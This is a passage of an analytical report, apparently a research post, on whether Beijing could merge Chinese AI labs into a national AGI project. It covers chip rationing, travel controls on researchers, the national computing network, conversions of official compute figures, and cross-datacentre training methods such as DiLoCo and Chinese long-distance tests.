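The state would probably have to force the richest AI companies into a national project. Beijing can already stop these companies from importing chips, sending researchers abroad, selling themselves to foreigners or launching a chatbot that regulators haven't checked. To merge them, officials would also have to tell the companies what to do with the chips and people they already have, and there is much less evidence of Beijing doing that.

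### Chips

Beijing controls purchases of Nvidia chips strictly but mostly without published rules. Officials tell companies privately what they may buy, and the public learns of it from reporters' unnamed sources. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported guidance that data centres built with state money must use only Chinese AI chips. This guidance is the closest thing to a general requirement to use domestic AI chips, but it doesn't cover privately funded data centres.

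Nvidia's H200 chip is an example of how the state rations chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

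In November several big internet companies had about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile equals about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted in China early in the year. Beijing is keeping the chips out to protect Chinese chipmakers, which would be a strange choice if it had decided to put the race for AGI above everything else.

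The sizes of the deliveries are also evidence against a national project. Officials make companies justify their requests, so they learn about the companies' plans and can favour one of them. But they seem to have given competitors roughly equal amounts, whereas a planner who wanted one very strong laboratory would have given it everything.

Companies still decide what to order. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, more than four times the capital of the national AI fund. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the industry ministry has signalled it could let some companies buy a new Nvidia workstation chip. Companies also get around the controls. Small quantities of H200s reach the mainland through intermediaries, and by October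 a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times the price a year earlier.

Officials have more direct influence over Chinese chips, because nearly all the designers depend on one partly state-owned manufacturer, SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen chip companies are competing for SMIC's most suitable production lines. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials had begun to intervene in who got SMIC's output, with Huawei given priority. This intervention allocates a scarce resource among chip designers, but news coverage up to early December 2026 contains no similar account of officials dividing finished Chinese accelerators among DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other model developers.

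### People

The state has tightened its control over researchers faster than over anything else the companies have. In early 2025, officials were only advising AI leaders to avoid trips to the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal. Since early 2026, some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad, as Bloomberg first reported in May. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, adds that the restrictions are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether all the families face the same rules. Officials reportedly plan to extend the restrictions to more people.

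China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and employees of state-owned companies, as the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) notes. It now restricts travel by employees of private companies in the same way.

All of this rests on unnamed sources, but the State Council also published new exit and entry regulations in July 2026, which took effect on 15 September. Citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can be barred from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Those who do something illegal abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that the authorities can easily adjust what counts as an offence and that outsiders will learn how they use the power only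 from actual cases.

The published regulations don't fully explain the reported practice. According to Newtalk, they cover people who have broken export or technology rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. An executive's teenage child who needs permission for a holiday hasn't broken any such rule, so the approvals probably come from private instructions, like the chip controls.

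Officials would need this kind of power to run a secret laboratory, but it isn't enough to create one. Researchers who can't leave China can still quit their jobs, as Zhou Chang did at ByteDance in November. The controls could even make talent harder to gather. InternetUA (2026), citing the Bloomberg article, reports that ambitious researchers may emigrate early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list.

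### Models and ownership

Regulators have the clearest legal power when a company offers a model to the public. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. According to ChinaTalk, Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the rules and a licence before releasing it to everyone. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that regulators had registered 748 generative AI services nationally by the end of 2025, but the number comes from a ChatGPT answer reproduced there.

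The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they give regulators a lot of control over chatbots but little over the unreleased research models that would matter most to an AGI project. Regulators can still investigate companies. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. That inquiry concerns how the companies handled data and doesn't give the state control of their research.

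Some accounts make routine oversight sound like a takeover. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a "sweeping inspection" of Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and others. The inspectors came from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a state-founded body that the companies belong to, and were collecting examples of how companies manage risk.

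The state also owns small stakes in firms. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, according to company records. Investors call such a stake a golden share because it carries far more influence than its size suggests. This one gave the state a say in a news and video business, where censorship was the obvious concern. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is smaller, at about 0.3%.

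Party organisations are present in more companies than state shareholdings are. China's Company Law requires companies to let the Party set up branches and to provide the conditions for their work, and Party rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three Party members. In a private company, a branch can pass on instructions and report on the staff's mood, but the law doesn't put it in charge of management. There is no good public evidence that Party branches choose which models the frontier firms train.

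Beijing has been much more forceful about foreign buyers. At the end of 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. InternetUA reports that the Chinese government later made Meta undo the deal and took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Published rules in force since January 2021 let officials review foreign investments for security risks. The Manus case is the best evidence that Beijing can override the wishes of an AI company's owners, even when they have left the country. But Beijing only reversed a foreign purchase and did not give Manus to a Chinese competitor.

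No published rule prohibits releasing model weights, and no press report up to early December 2026 describes an order to withhold them. For now, Moonshot can publish the best open model in the world, although researchers at some of its competitors need permission to take a holiday. The commerce ministry could probably create a rule against releasing weights quickly. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. It could add weights to the same list.

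### Has Beijing ordered anyone to merge?

Published rules and news reports up to early December 2026 contain no order to share unpublished research, surrender chips or merge laboratories. The closest published measure is still the 2025 plan to pool intellectual property from major state projects, which also requires participating firms to accept centralized arbitration, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A company can avoid both the pooling and the arbitration by staying out of those projects.

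If China's leaders declared a national defence mobilization, a law in force since 2010 would let the state requisition civilian property in return for compensation. Even without a mobilization, a few private conversations might be enough to make companies comply, because they have seen regulators halt Ant Group's listing.

The state could be coordinating AI firms more closely than outsiders can see. Beijing never announced that it had put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy, and regulators receive more information about algorithms than they publish. If five companies exchanged research results every month through a committee, there might be no public trace of it for a year or more. The merger in *AI 2027* begins this way, so outsiders cannot rule out its first step.

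The later steps would be harder to hide. The scenario's collective can use about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Companies couldn't hand over that much compute without neglecting their own products, and Alibaba and Tencent would have to explain the missing capacity to shareholders. The lack of public evidence is therefore fairly good evidence against a large merger, but weak evidence against a small information-sharing scheme.

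### What could push Beijing further?

A shortage of chips is the most immediate pressure. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), Chinese firms get roughly 30% of their AI compute from data centres overseas, and the American rule of 19 November now threatens that supply. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas compute to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Chinese firms may now lose that growth, which is about as large as all the compute ChinaTalk counted inside China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans.

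Replacing that compute at home will be difficult. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers have to wait more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects fierce competition for the remaining supply, in which Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba would do best and Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent from them. If Beijing valued those start-ups, it might ration compute, which is close to pooling it.

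But Beijing could more easily let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. This would require only official approval and would replace more than half of the compute that Chinese firms currently rent abroad. It would be odd to force through a merger first. A shortage also makes each company guard its chips more closely, so firms would resist pooling them most when it was most useful.

An American national project could have a similar effect by frightening Beijing. On a two-week trip to China, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked people what might make the government take AGI more seriously. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the US government would work fastest, especially if it openly aimed at American dominance. Such a project is also the trigger in the "Arms race" scenario. This reaction is plausible because Beijing's AI policy has often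 responded to American events, such as the release of ChatGPT and the export controls.

Todd's evidence is thin because most of the people he asked said they didn't know. A partial test came in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. A year later, no merger of Chinese AI companies had followed. The Genesis Mission doesn't merge AI companies or explicitly aim at AGI, so a project that did both might still provoke a stronger reaction. Even then, Beijing could respond by spending more on chips and backing several companies.

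A security incident might also persuade officials to move AGI development into one guarded laboratory, which would be easier to supervise than a dozen companies. The government tightened its controls on people after the Manus deal raised fears of losing technology and talent. If American spies stole the weights of an unreleased Chinese model, or a Chinese AI agent caused serious damage, officials might conclude that they couldn't trust the companies to protect such systems.

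So far Beijing has reacted to such fears with narrower measures. It restricted travel after Manus. In its May 2026 guidance on AI agents, it named loss of control as a danger and asked for access limits, audits and security testing, according to Cowhig. These measures leave the companies separate. A bad enough incident could also persuade leaders to slow AI down, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged.

The last possible trigger is AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Once software does much of a researcher's work, a laboratory can turn extra chips into extra research, so dividing chips among a dozen rivals holds back progress more than before. A small American lead could also grow quickly. Chinese leaders who saw this happening might think they had only months to act.

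Beijing would first have to notice the most important progress, which would happen inside companies that had reasons to exaggerate or hide it. Merging the companies also might not be the right response. If AI systems did most of the research, bringing human researchers together would matter less than getting chips to whichever company had the best system. Beijing could do that by lending one company its rivals' compute, much as the president does in the "Take-off" scenario.

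### What would a merger look like from outside?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no whole-nation push to centralize AI resources. It suggested watching for the government or major investors to start radically concentrating resources while changing their public tone. Investors have since put more than 150 billion yuan into DeepSeek, but official plans still favour open models and several competing approaches. More specific signs would help distinguish a merger from ordinary business.

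| Sign | Ordinary explanation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most new accelerators go to one laboratory | It outbid the others | H200s reportedly went to several companies in lots of about 10,000 |
| Companies train on rivals' chips without paying a normal price | The owner of the chips has invested in the company using them | Start-ups rent from rivals; no reports of compulsory sharing |
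| Whole teams from several firms join one employer within weeks | Poaching, or a firm leaving the market | Researchers change jobs one at a time |
| Leading firms stop publishing papers and weights at about the same time | Closed models earn more money | Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed; Moonshot published K3.1 Pro |
| Regulators halt AI companies' share listings | A weak market or an unrelated investigation | Moonshot has filed to list in Hong Kong |

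Chip deliveries would probably give the earliest warning of a centralized project, because reporters already follow them closely and a laboratory can't do without them. Publications would be a slower guide, because companies often release work months after finishing it, and papers could keep appearing after their authors had moved to a shared project. A halt to stock market listings would be visible but hard to interpret. Beijing would have a good reason to halt them early, though, since it would have to compensate or overrule every new shareholder.

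## What does the national computing network connect?

China already has an official programme for sharing computing power between data centres, but in practice this national computing network mostly connects databases. Officials can see what many data centres have and how busy they are, and customers can look for machines to rent. The programme sounds a lot like the pooling in *AI 2027*, but the owners still decide who uses their chips.

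### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The network grew out of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan the NDRC launched in 2022 to direct new data centres to eight hubs containing ten clusters. The rich coastal cities supply most of the demand, and the western provinces supply cheap electricity, cool air and land, according to American Affairs. Four hubs are in the west, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The others are around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta, and Chengdu and Chongqing. Xiong (2026) reports in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* that 36 data centres in Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, serve Huawei, the retailer JD.com and others.

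In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of six national networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, city pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry, MIIT, expects China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure by the end of 2030. That sum covers telecommunications networks as well as data centres.

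Companies do much of the building, and some of the largest builders are state-owned. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, well above what the secured zone in *AI 2027* uses in August 2027. But that capacity is spread over many places, and much of it may not be running yet.

More than 70 high-capacity data links now connect the hubs to one another and to other important regions. The delay between hubs is too short for a chatbot user to notice. In 2025 it was no more than 20 milliseconds, according to Huanqiu.

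### Guizhou

The three state-owned telephone companies started building data centres in Guizhou, a mountainous province in the south-west, in late 2013, long before it became a hub. The average temperature is about 15°C, which saves on cooling, and hydroelectric power is plentiful. Huawei's cloud business estimates that computing costs about 30% less there than on the coast, according to the provincial newspaper, Guizhou Daily. The province's capacity has grown from 0.84 EFLOPS at the start of the decade to 179 in October 2026, close to its target of 190 for the year. Another western site, the cluster at Qingyang in Gansu, is larger, with 306 EFLOPS according to Xinhua.

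Guizhou's 50 main data centres, some of them unfinished, have many owners. The telephone companies, Huawei, Tencent and Apple all have large sites there. Alibaba, Baidu and government bodies such as the central bank and the water ministry have also moved in, according to another Guizhou Daily article.

Customers pay for most of this. Computing services in Guizhou earned 82.4 billion yuan in 2025, over 90% of it on market terms, according to the provincial broadcaster. By August 2026 the province had paid out a total of about 138 million yuan in compute vouchers, less than 0.2% of revenue for 2025. The subsidies may grow, because in April the province raised its support for AI computing from 3% to 30% of the bill.

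More than 90% of the Guizhou hub's users are outside the province. In its best-known job, a centre there rendered over 40% of the special effects for the animated film *Ne Zha 2* in 80 or 90 days. Animation suits a distant data centre because computers can draw each frame separately and send back the finished pictures. Some of the training for Huawei's PanGu, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models also took place in Guizhou. These three competitors have used the same hub, but nothing suggests that they shared machines or results there.

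### Listing, sending and splitting

Connecting data centres can mean listing their capacity in a catalogue, sending a whole job to whichever one has room, or splitting one job across several at once. For a listing, owners only have to disclose their capacity. To accept whole jobs, they must also run outside users' work at an agreed price. Splitting a job requires them to run compatible software and synchronize their machines.

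China has made the most progress with listing, in which providers choose what computing products to put on sale. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provinces had joined MIIT's computing platform by August 2025. A year later, all 31 provincial-level regions on the mainland were connected, and more than 200 providers were offering about 2,000 computing products, according to a People's Posts and Telecommunications News report carried by Xinhua.

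The National Data Administration has a separate system, which monitored 1,450 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of July 2026. That was 59% of the 2,450 EFLOPS the agency counted nationwide, according to 刘 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, gave a higher figure at the World AI Conference that month. He said that about 70% of China's computing resources were in a unified database that updates in real time, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). He may have been describing a different database, or including ordinary computers as well as AI chips.

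The 1,450 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, which happens to be the amount of compute *AI 2027* projects the Chinese collective will be using in mid-2026. Beijing can therefore see roughly as much compute as it pools in the scenario.

The government's construction plan for the network's nodes sets out in detail how jobs are sent to computing centres. A provider registers its machines and receives an identifying code for them. Software then connects to the provider's system and tracks what is available. A customer searches by technical requirements, the node recommends a match, and the customer's data goes to the chosen centre. Regulators have approved 17 regional nodes, and Guizhou is building one through a consortium that includes China Telecom.

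MIIT's action plan for interconnecting compute aims to link the "public" capacity of the leading computing companies by the end of 2026 and nearly all public capacity nationwide by 2028. "Public" presumably means capacity that outsiders can use. If so, the plan leaves out the chips that ByteDance or DeepSeek keep for their own research, which would be most useful to an AGI project.

There is much less evidence of jobs moving through the state's systems. A scheduling platform in Shanghai had 15 providers and 18 EFLOPS of capacity in 2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). But this capacity was open to "collaboration and negotiations", so the platform sounds more like a marketplace than a dispatcher. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that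 more than 20 organisations that schedule computing jobs joined the National Data Administration's platform in August 2026, and that officials still describe the platform as being for testing and verification.

Official statements claim more than this. The September report on MIIT's platform says China has entered a stage of "full-chain scheduling", but a paragraph later it lists putting integrated scheduling into practice as a next step. An article in the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper says Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, still needs breakthroughs in how efficiently it schedules work across regions. Guizhou's distant customers show that jobs can run far from the people who submit them, but those customers may have chosen a provider and rented its machines themselves.

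Gao is more cautious about the timetable. He expects selected participants to start coordinating computing tasks over the next five years, at first within companies or between firms that already cooperate. In the last stage, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where they were running, which Gao thinks could take one or two decades. Even that stage seems to involve sending whole jobs from one provider to another. Gao did not promise that several data centres would work together on one job, which is technically much harder when the job is training a large model.

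The slow timetable is only weak evidence against a national AGI project, though. Gao is describing a public utility with thousands of buyers and sellers, which needs common standards, prices and billing. A project with a single customer would need almost none of that. If Beijing ordered the owners of the five largest data centres to give their machines to DeepSeek, engineers could connect the data centres directly.

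A few very large sites would matter more to such a project than many smaller ones. CAICT says that pretraining a large general-purpose model takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips, while small and medium-sized centres can adapt models, run them, or train small ones. China is also building bigger clusters. At the conference where Gao spoke, the state-backed manufacturer Sugon announced that it had completed one with 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators.

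### How many chips is 2,185 EFLOPS?

The official totals mean little without the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 does about 1 petaflop (a thousandth of an EFLOPS) with 16-bit numbers and about 2 with 8-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because the chip skips zeros that appear in a fixed pattern, so the same H100 can be counted as 1 petaflop or 4. Training rarely benefits from skipping zeros, so the ordinary "dense" speed is a better guide.

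| Date | Official AI compute (EFLOPS) | Agency | H100s if 16-bit, dense | H100s if 8-bit, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.6 million | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | National Data Administration | 1.9 million | 480,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.2 million | 550,000 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration | 2.5 million | 620,000 |
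| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.6 million | 650,000 |

Officials report computing speeds for 16-bit numbers. The National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper labels the June total "FP16", the usual abbreviation for this format. The National Data Administration's totals for July and for December 2025 have the same label, with the December total appearing in Huanqiu. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives the September figure without mentioning the format, but the figure continues MIIT's series. None of these labels indicates whether the speeds are dense or sparse.

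Guizhou's figures suggest that it measures computing power at dense 16-bit speeds. In August the province had 176 EFLOPS, about 98% of it for AI, and more than 420,000 AI chips, which works out to about 0.41 petaflops per AI chip. By ChinaTalk's conversions, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's speed and the 910C about three-quarters, or roughly 0.33 and 0.76 petaflops with dense 16-bit numbers. An average of 0.41 is about right for a province with many Huawei chips, most of them the older 910B. If Guizhou were counting sparse 8-bit speeds, its average chip would be only a tenth as fast as an H100.

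National figures also work out to about 0.41 petaflops a chip. The research firm IDC's numbers imply that suppliers shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The data administration's total rose by about 810 EFLOPS over the same period, if the June total was 2,400 EFLOPS, a figure Internet Info Agency attributes to the head of the National Institute of Data Development. The match is partly luck, since chips take time to install and IDC's count may miss smuggled ones.

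ChinaTalk's independent count also suggests that the official figures use dense 16-bit speeds. It found about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in early 2026. The official total for December comes to 1.6 million if the speeds are dense and 16-bit, but 400,000 if they are sparse and 8-bit. The lower figure is about a third of ChinaTalk's total even when every range is taken at its low end. So 2,185 EFLOPS probably means about 2.2 million H100s, and Guizhou's target of 190 EFLOPS about 190,000 rather than 48,000.

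Even with the right conversion, the totals have other problems. MIIT's and the data administration's figures for June differ by more than 200 EFLOPS, which is more than all of Guizhou's capacity. Comparisons over time are risky because MIIT reported 90 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2024 and 788 in June 2025, and the simplest explanation for most of that jump is a switch from measuring at 32-bit precision to 16-bit. The totals also add up the chips' peak speeds regardless of location, so a thousand small centres can count for as much as one huge cluster.

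MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 9.9 million H100s. In *AI 2027*, China already has about 8.3 million in August 2027. The official target looks cautious, since capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026 and would pass 9,800 EFLOPS in early 2028 if that growth rate continued. Even at that rate, China would have the equivalent of only roughly 6 million H100s in August 2027, fewer than in the scenario.

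### How much is out of reach?

The official totals leave out the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of these rentals is a cluster that ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. If the rentals stayed at about a million H100-equivalents through July, Chinese firms had access to roughly 3.5 million that month. The data administration's platform monitored about 42% of that total. Another 29% was in China but unmonitored, and the remaining 29% was abroad.

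Private ownership is harder to estimate, because neither agency publishes a breakdown. Foreign chips, legal and smuggled, made up about half of the compute that ChinaTalk found inside China. Private internet companies have probably bought most of these, since state-funded data centres are under pressure to use Chinese chips. Private companies also own Chinese chips, but state-owned telephone companies have bought some Nvidia chips, which lowers the private share. A reasonable guess is that private companies own at least half of the AI compute in China. If overseas rentals are included, close to two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese firms is either privately owned or abroad.

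The network can still include some privately owned capacity, since Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds and gain from selling spare capacity through another channel. But no rule published so far lets the network force them to offer machines they want to use themselves. In Guizhou, where more than 96% of capacity is reportedly in use, a scheduler could redistribute little without turning away paying customers.

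Beijing's plan for using chips more efficiently may increase private companies' share of them. Only about 28% of Chinese computing runs in the cloud, compared with about 60% in America, according to CAICT figures that Kendra Schaefer cites in DigiChina. Many state-owned companies and government agencies keep their own small data centres, which compete for the same scarce chips. The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages these organisations to move to public clouds, including Alibaba's and Huawei's. This would leave fewer chips in scattered server rooms and put more in the hands of companies that train their own models and so have a strong incentive to keep the best chips for themselves.

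## Could one model be trained on scattered and mixed chips?

A pooled AGI project might have to train one model across several data centres, with the chips exchanging results throughout the run. Chinese telecom companies have done this between cities, but their published tests used only about a thousand chips.

By a rough calculation, a Chinese project would outgrow one site somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 150 days, the time Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for their largest planned run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times GPT-4, would need about 190,000 H100s, which one very large site could hold. Their run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1.9 million, slightly more than all the compute ChinaTalk counted inside China in early 2026. The project would have to join most of the country's data centres to attempt it, whatever chips they contained.

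### How chips share the work

Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing a training run. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients (the numbers that determine how each weight should change) so that the copies stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts two such exchanges per layer each time text passes forward through the model. A signal takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km through fibre. If a 96-layer model like the one trained in the paper were split across that distance, the chips would wait at least 1.4 seconds during every forward pass, and one training step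 can include hundreds of passes. For this reason, engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within a single server.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. The first group processes a small portion of text, sends its output to the next group and starts on another portion. Gradients later pass back through the groups in reverse order. In the *H2* model, each token passed between groups requires sending 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. A step of 8 million tokens therefore sends about 130 GB forward and as much back, in small pieces that can travel while the chips calculate. Data parallelism instead has to exchange the model's full gradients, which total 200 GB, by the end of the step.

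Pipelines become more attractive as models grow, because doubling a layer's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation. Their drawback is idle time, since the last group sits idle until the first portion of text reaches it. With four groups and 16 portions, each group works about 84% of the time, and long distances between groups increase the idle time.

Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing, described what each method requires in a 2025 white paper on training across regions.

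| Method | What the chips exchange | Network required |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model, every step | Hundreds of Gbit/s for about a thousand chips |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results inside every layer | Responses within microseconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | One layer's output for each portion of text | Tens of Gbit/s |

The white paper therefore recommends using only pipeline parallelism between data centres. *CrossPipe* (2025) also finds it the most feasible method over long distances.

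### The cost of distance

A model with a trillion parameters has about 2 TB of gradients in 16-bit numbers. Sending them between sites over a 400 Gbit/s link takes 40 seconds. If a training step takes 10 to 20 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after each one, they will spend 67% to 80% of their time waiting. If they exchange updates only every hundred steps, they will spend 2% to 4% of their time waiting.

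A rich project could instead buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network of 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre that would train a 72-trillion-parameter model and exchange gradients after every five-second step. The links would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that they would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and that using them would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

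No one has built anything like this, but smaller versions exist. Google trained its Gemini models across several sites with data parallelism, according to a page of notes titled *multicluster training*. Epoch AI cites an Nvidia test of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The cheaper approach is to exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, gives each site its own copy of the model to train separately for a hundred steps or more. Each site then subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference. If the shared model began with weights *θ* and site *m* ended with *θₘ*, the combined update for *M* sites is

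Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θₘ*)

DiLoCo treats this average as one large gradient. It also carries over part of the previous update, which works much better than simply averaging the weights. All the sites then resume training from the same new model.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. But going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), however, finds that DiLoCo often beat ordinary training while cutting communication more than a hundredfold. The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI compares eight DiLoCo sites with one,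 not with ordinary training. They suggest that a project should use a few large sites rather than dozens of small ones.

Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the delays caused by communication between sites. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model's weights into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo also doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. A central program averages the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more text.

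*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. The paper's system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without the failed machines. The 5-billion-parameter models trained by the two methods scored about the same. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

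The largest run of this kind reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, contributed to each update. They sent only the largest changes, as 2-bit numbers, and saved the rest for later. Every 20 minutes of computation required 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model one-seventh the size, they were busy 82% of the time.

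Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. But by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI thinks these methods could work at frontier scale but doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. A Chinese national project would have far more chips if it could get them from their owners.

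### Tests between Chinese cities

China Telecom has tested training a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs across data centres 120 km apart. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that training ran at more than 95% of the speed of a single site. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, a paper from China Telecom and Huawei published in July 2026, describes a test of the same size over the same distance and puts the loss of speed at 3%.

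China Telecom later reached 97% to 99% over 500 km with a 177-billion-parameter model, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The sites, in Beijing and Tianjin, were much closer together, but the signal travelled the full 500 km around a loop of fibre.

These results are good, but the tests were fairly easy. The 500 km link carried 3.2 Tbit/s, enough to send the model's gradients in about 0.9 seconds. A trillion-parameter model's gradients would take five seconds. Adding chips would leave less time to send them, because ten times as many chips could finish the same step in a tenth of the time, while the gradients would be just as large. The tests therefore don't show that two sites with 50,000 chips each would also keep 97% of their speed.

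China Mobile has sent data over 5,000 km at 70 Gbit/s, China Electronics News reported in April 2025. At that speed, 2 TB takes nearly four minutes, so a project using DiLoCo would need to wait about 500 steps between exchanges to keep the loss to 2% to 4%. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025), from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, linked data centres of Huawei Ascend chips with a pipeline and cut idle time by up to 79%.

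Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom went furthest, training across 1,500 km on different makes of chip. Purple Mountain Laboratories complains that such announcements give few technical details. It also notes that none of the tests it reviewed combined data centres with different owners, which the pooling in *AI 2027* would require, and that engineers had set up nearly all the tests by hand.

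The institute doubts that frontier developers want to train on scattered and mixed chips, because they prefer nearby sites with the same chips and would use at most three sites. It thinks scattered machines are more useful to ordinary businesses that want to adapt a finished model using a few dozen chips. Purple Mountain Laboratories develops scheduling systems for such customers, so it has an interest in this view. But Epoch AI also expects developers to choose a single campus wherever they can get enough power.

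### Mixing makes of chip

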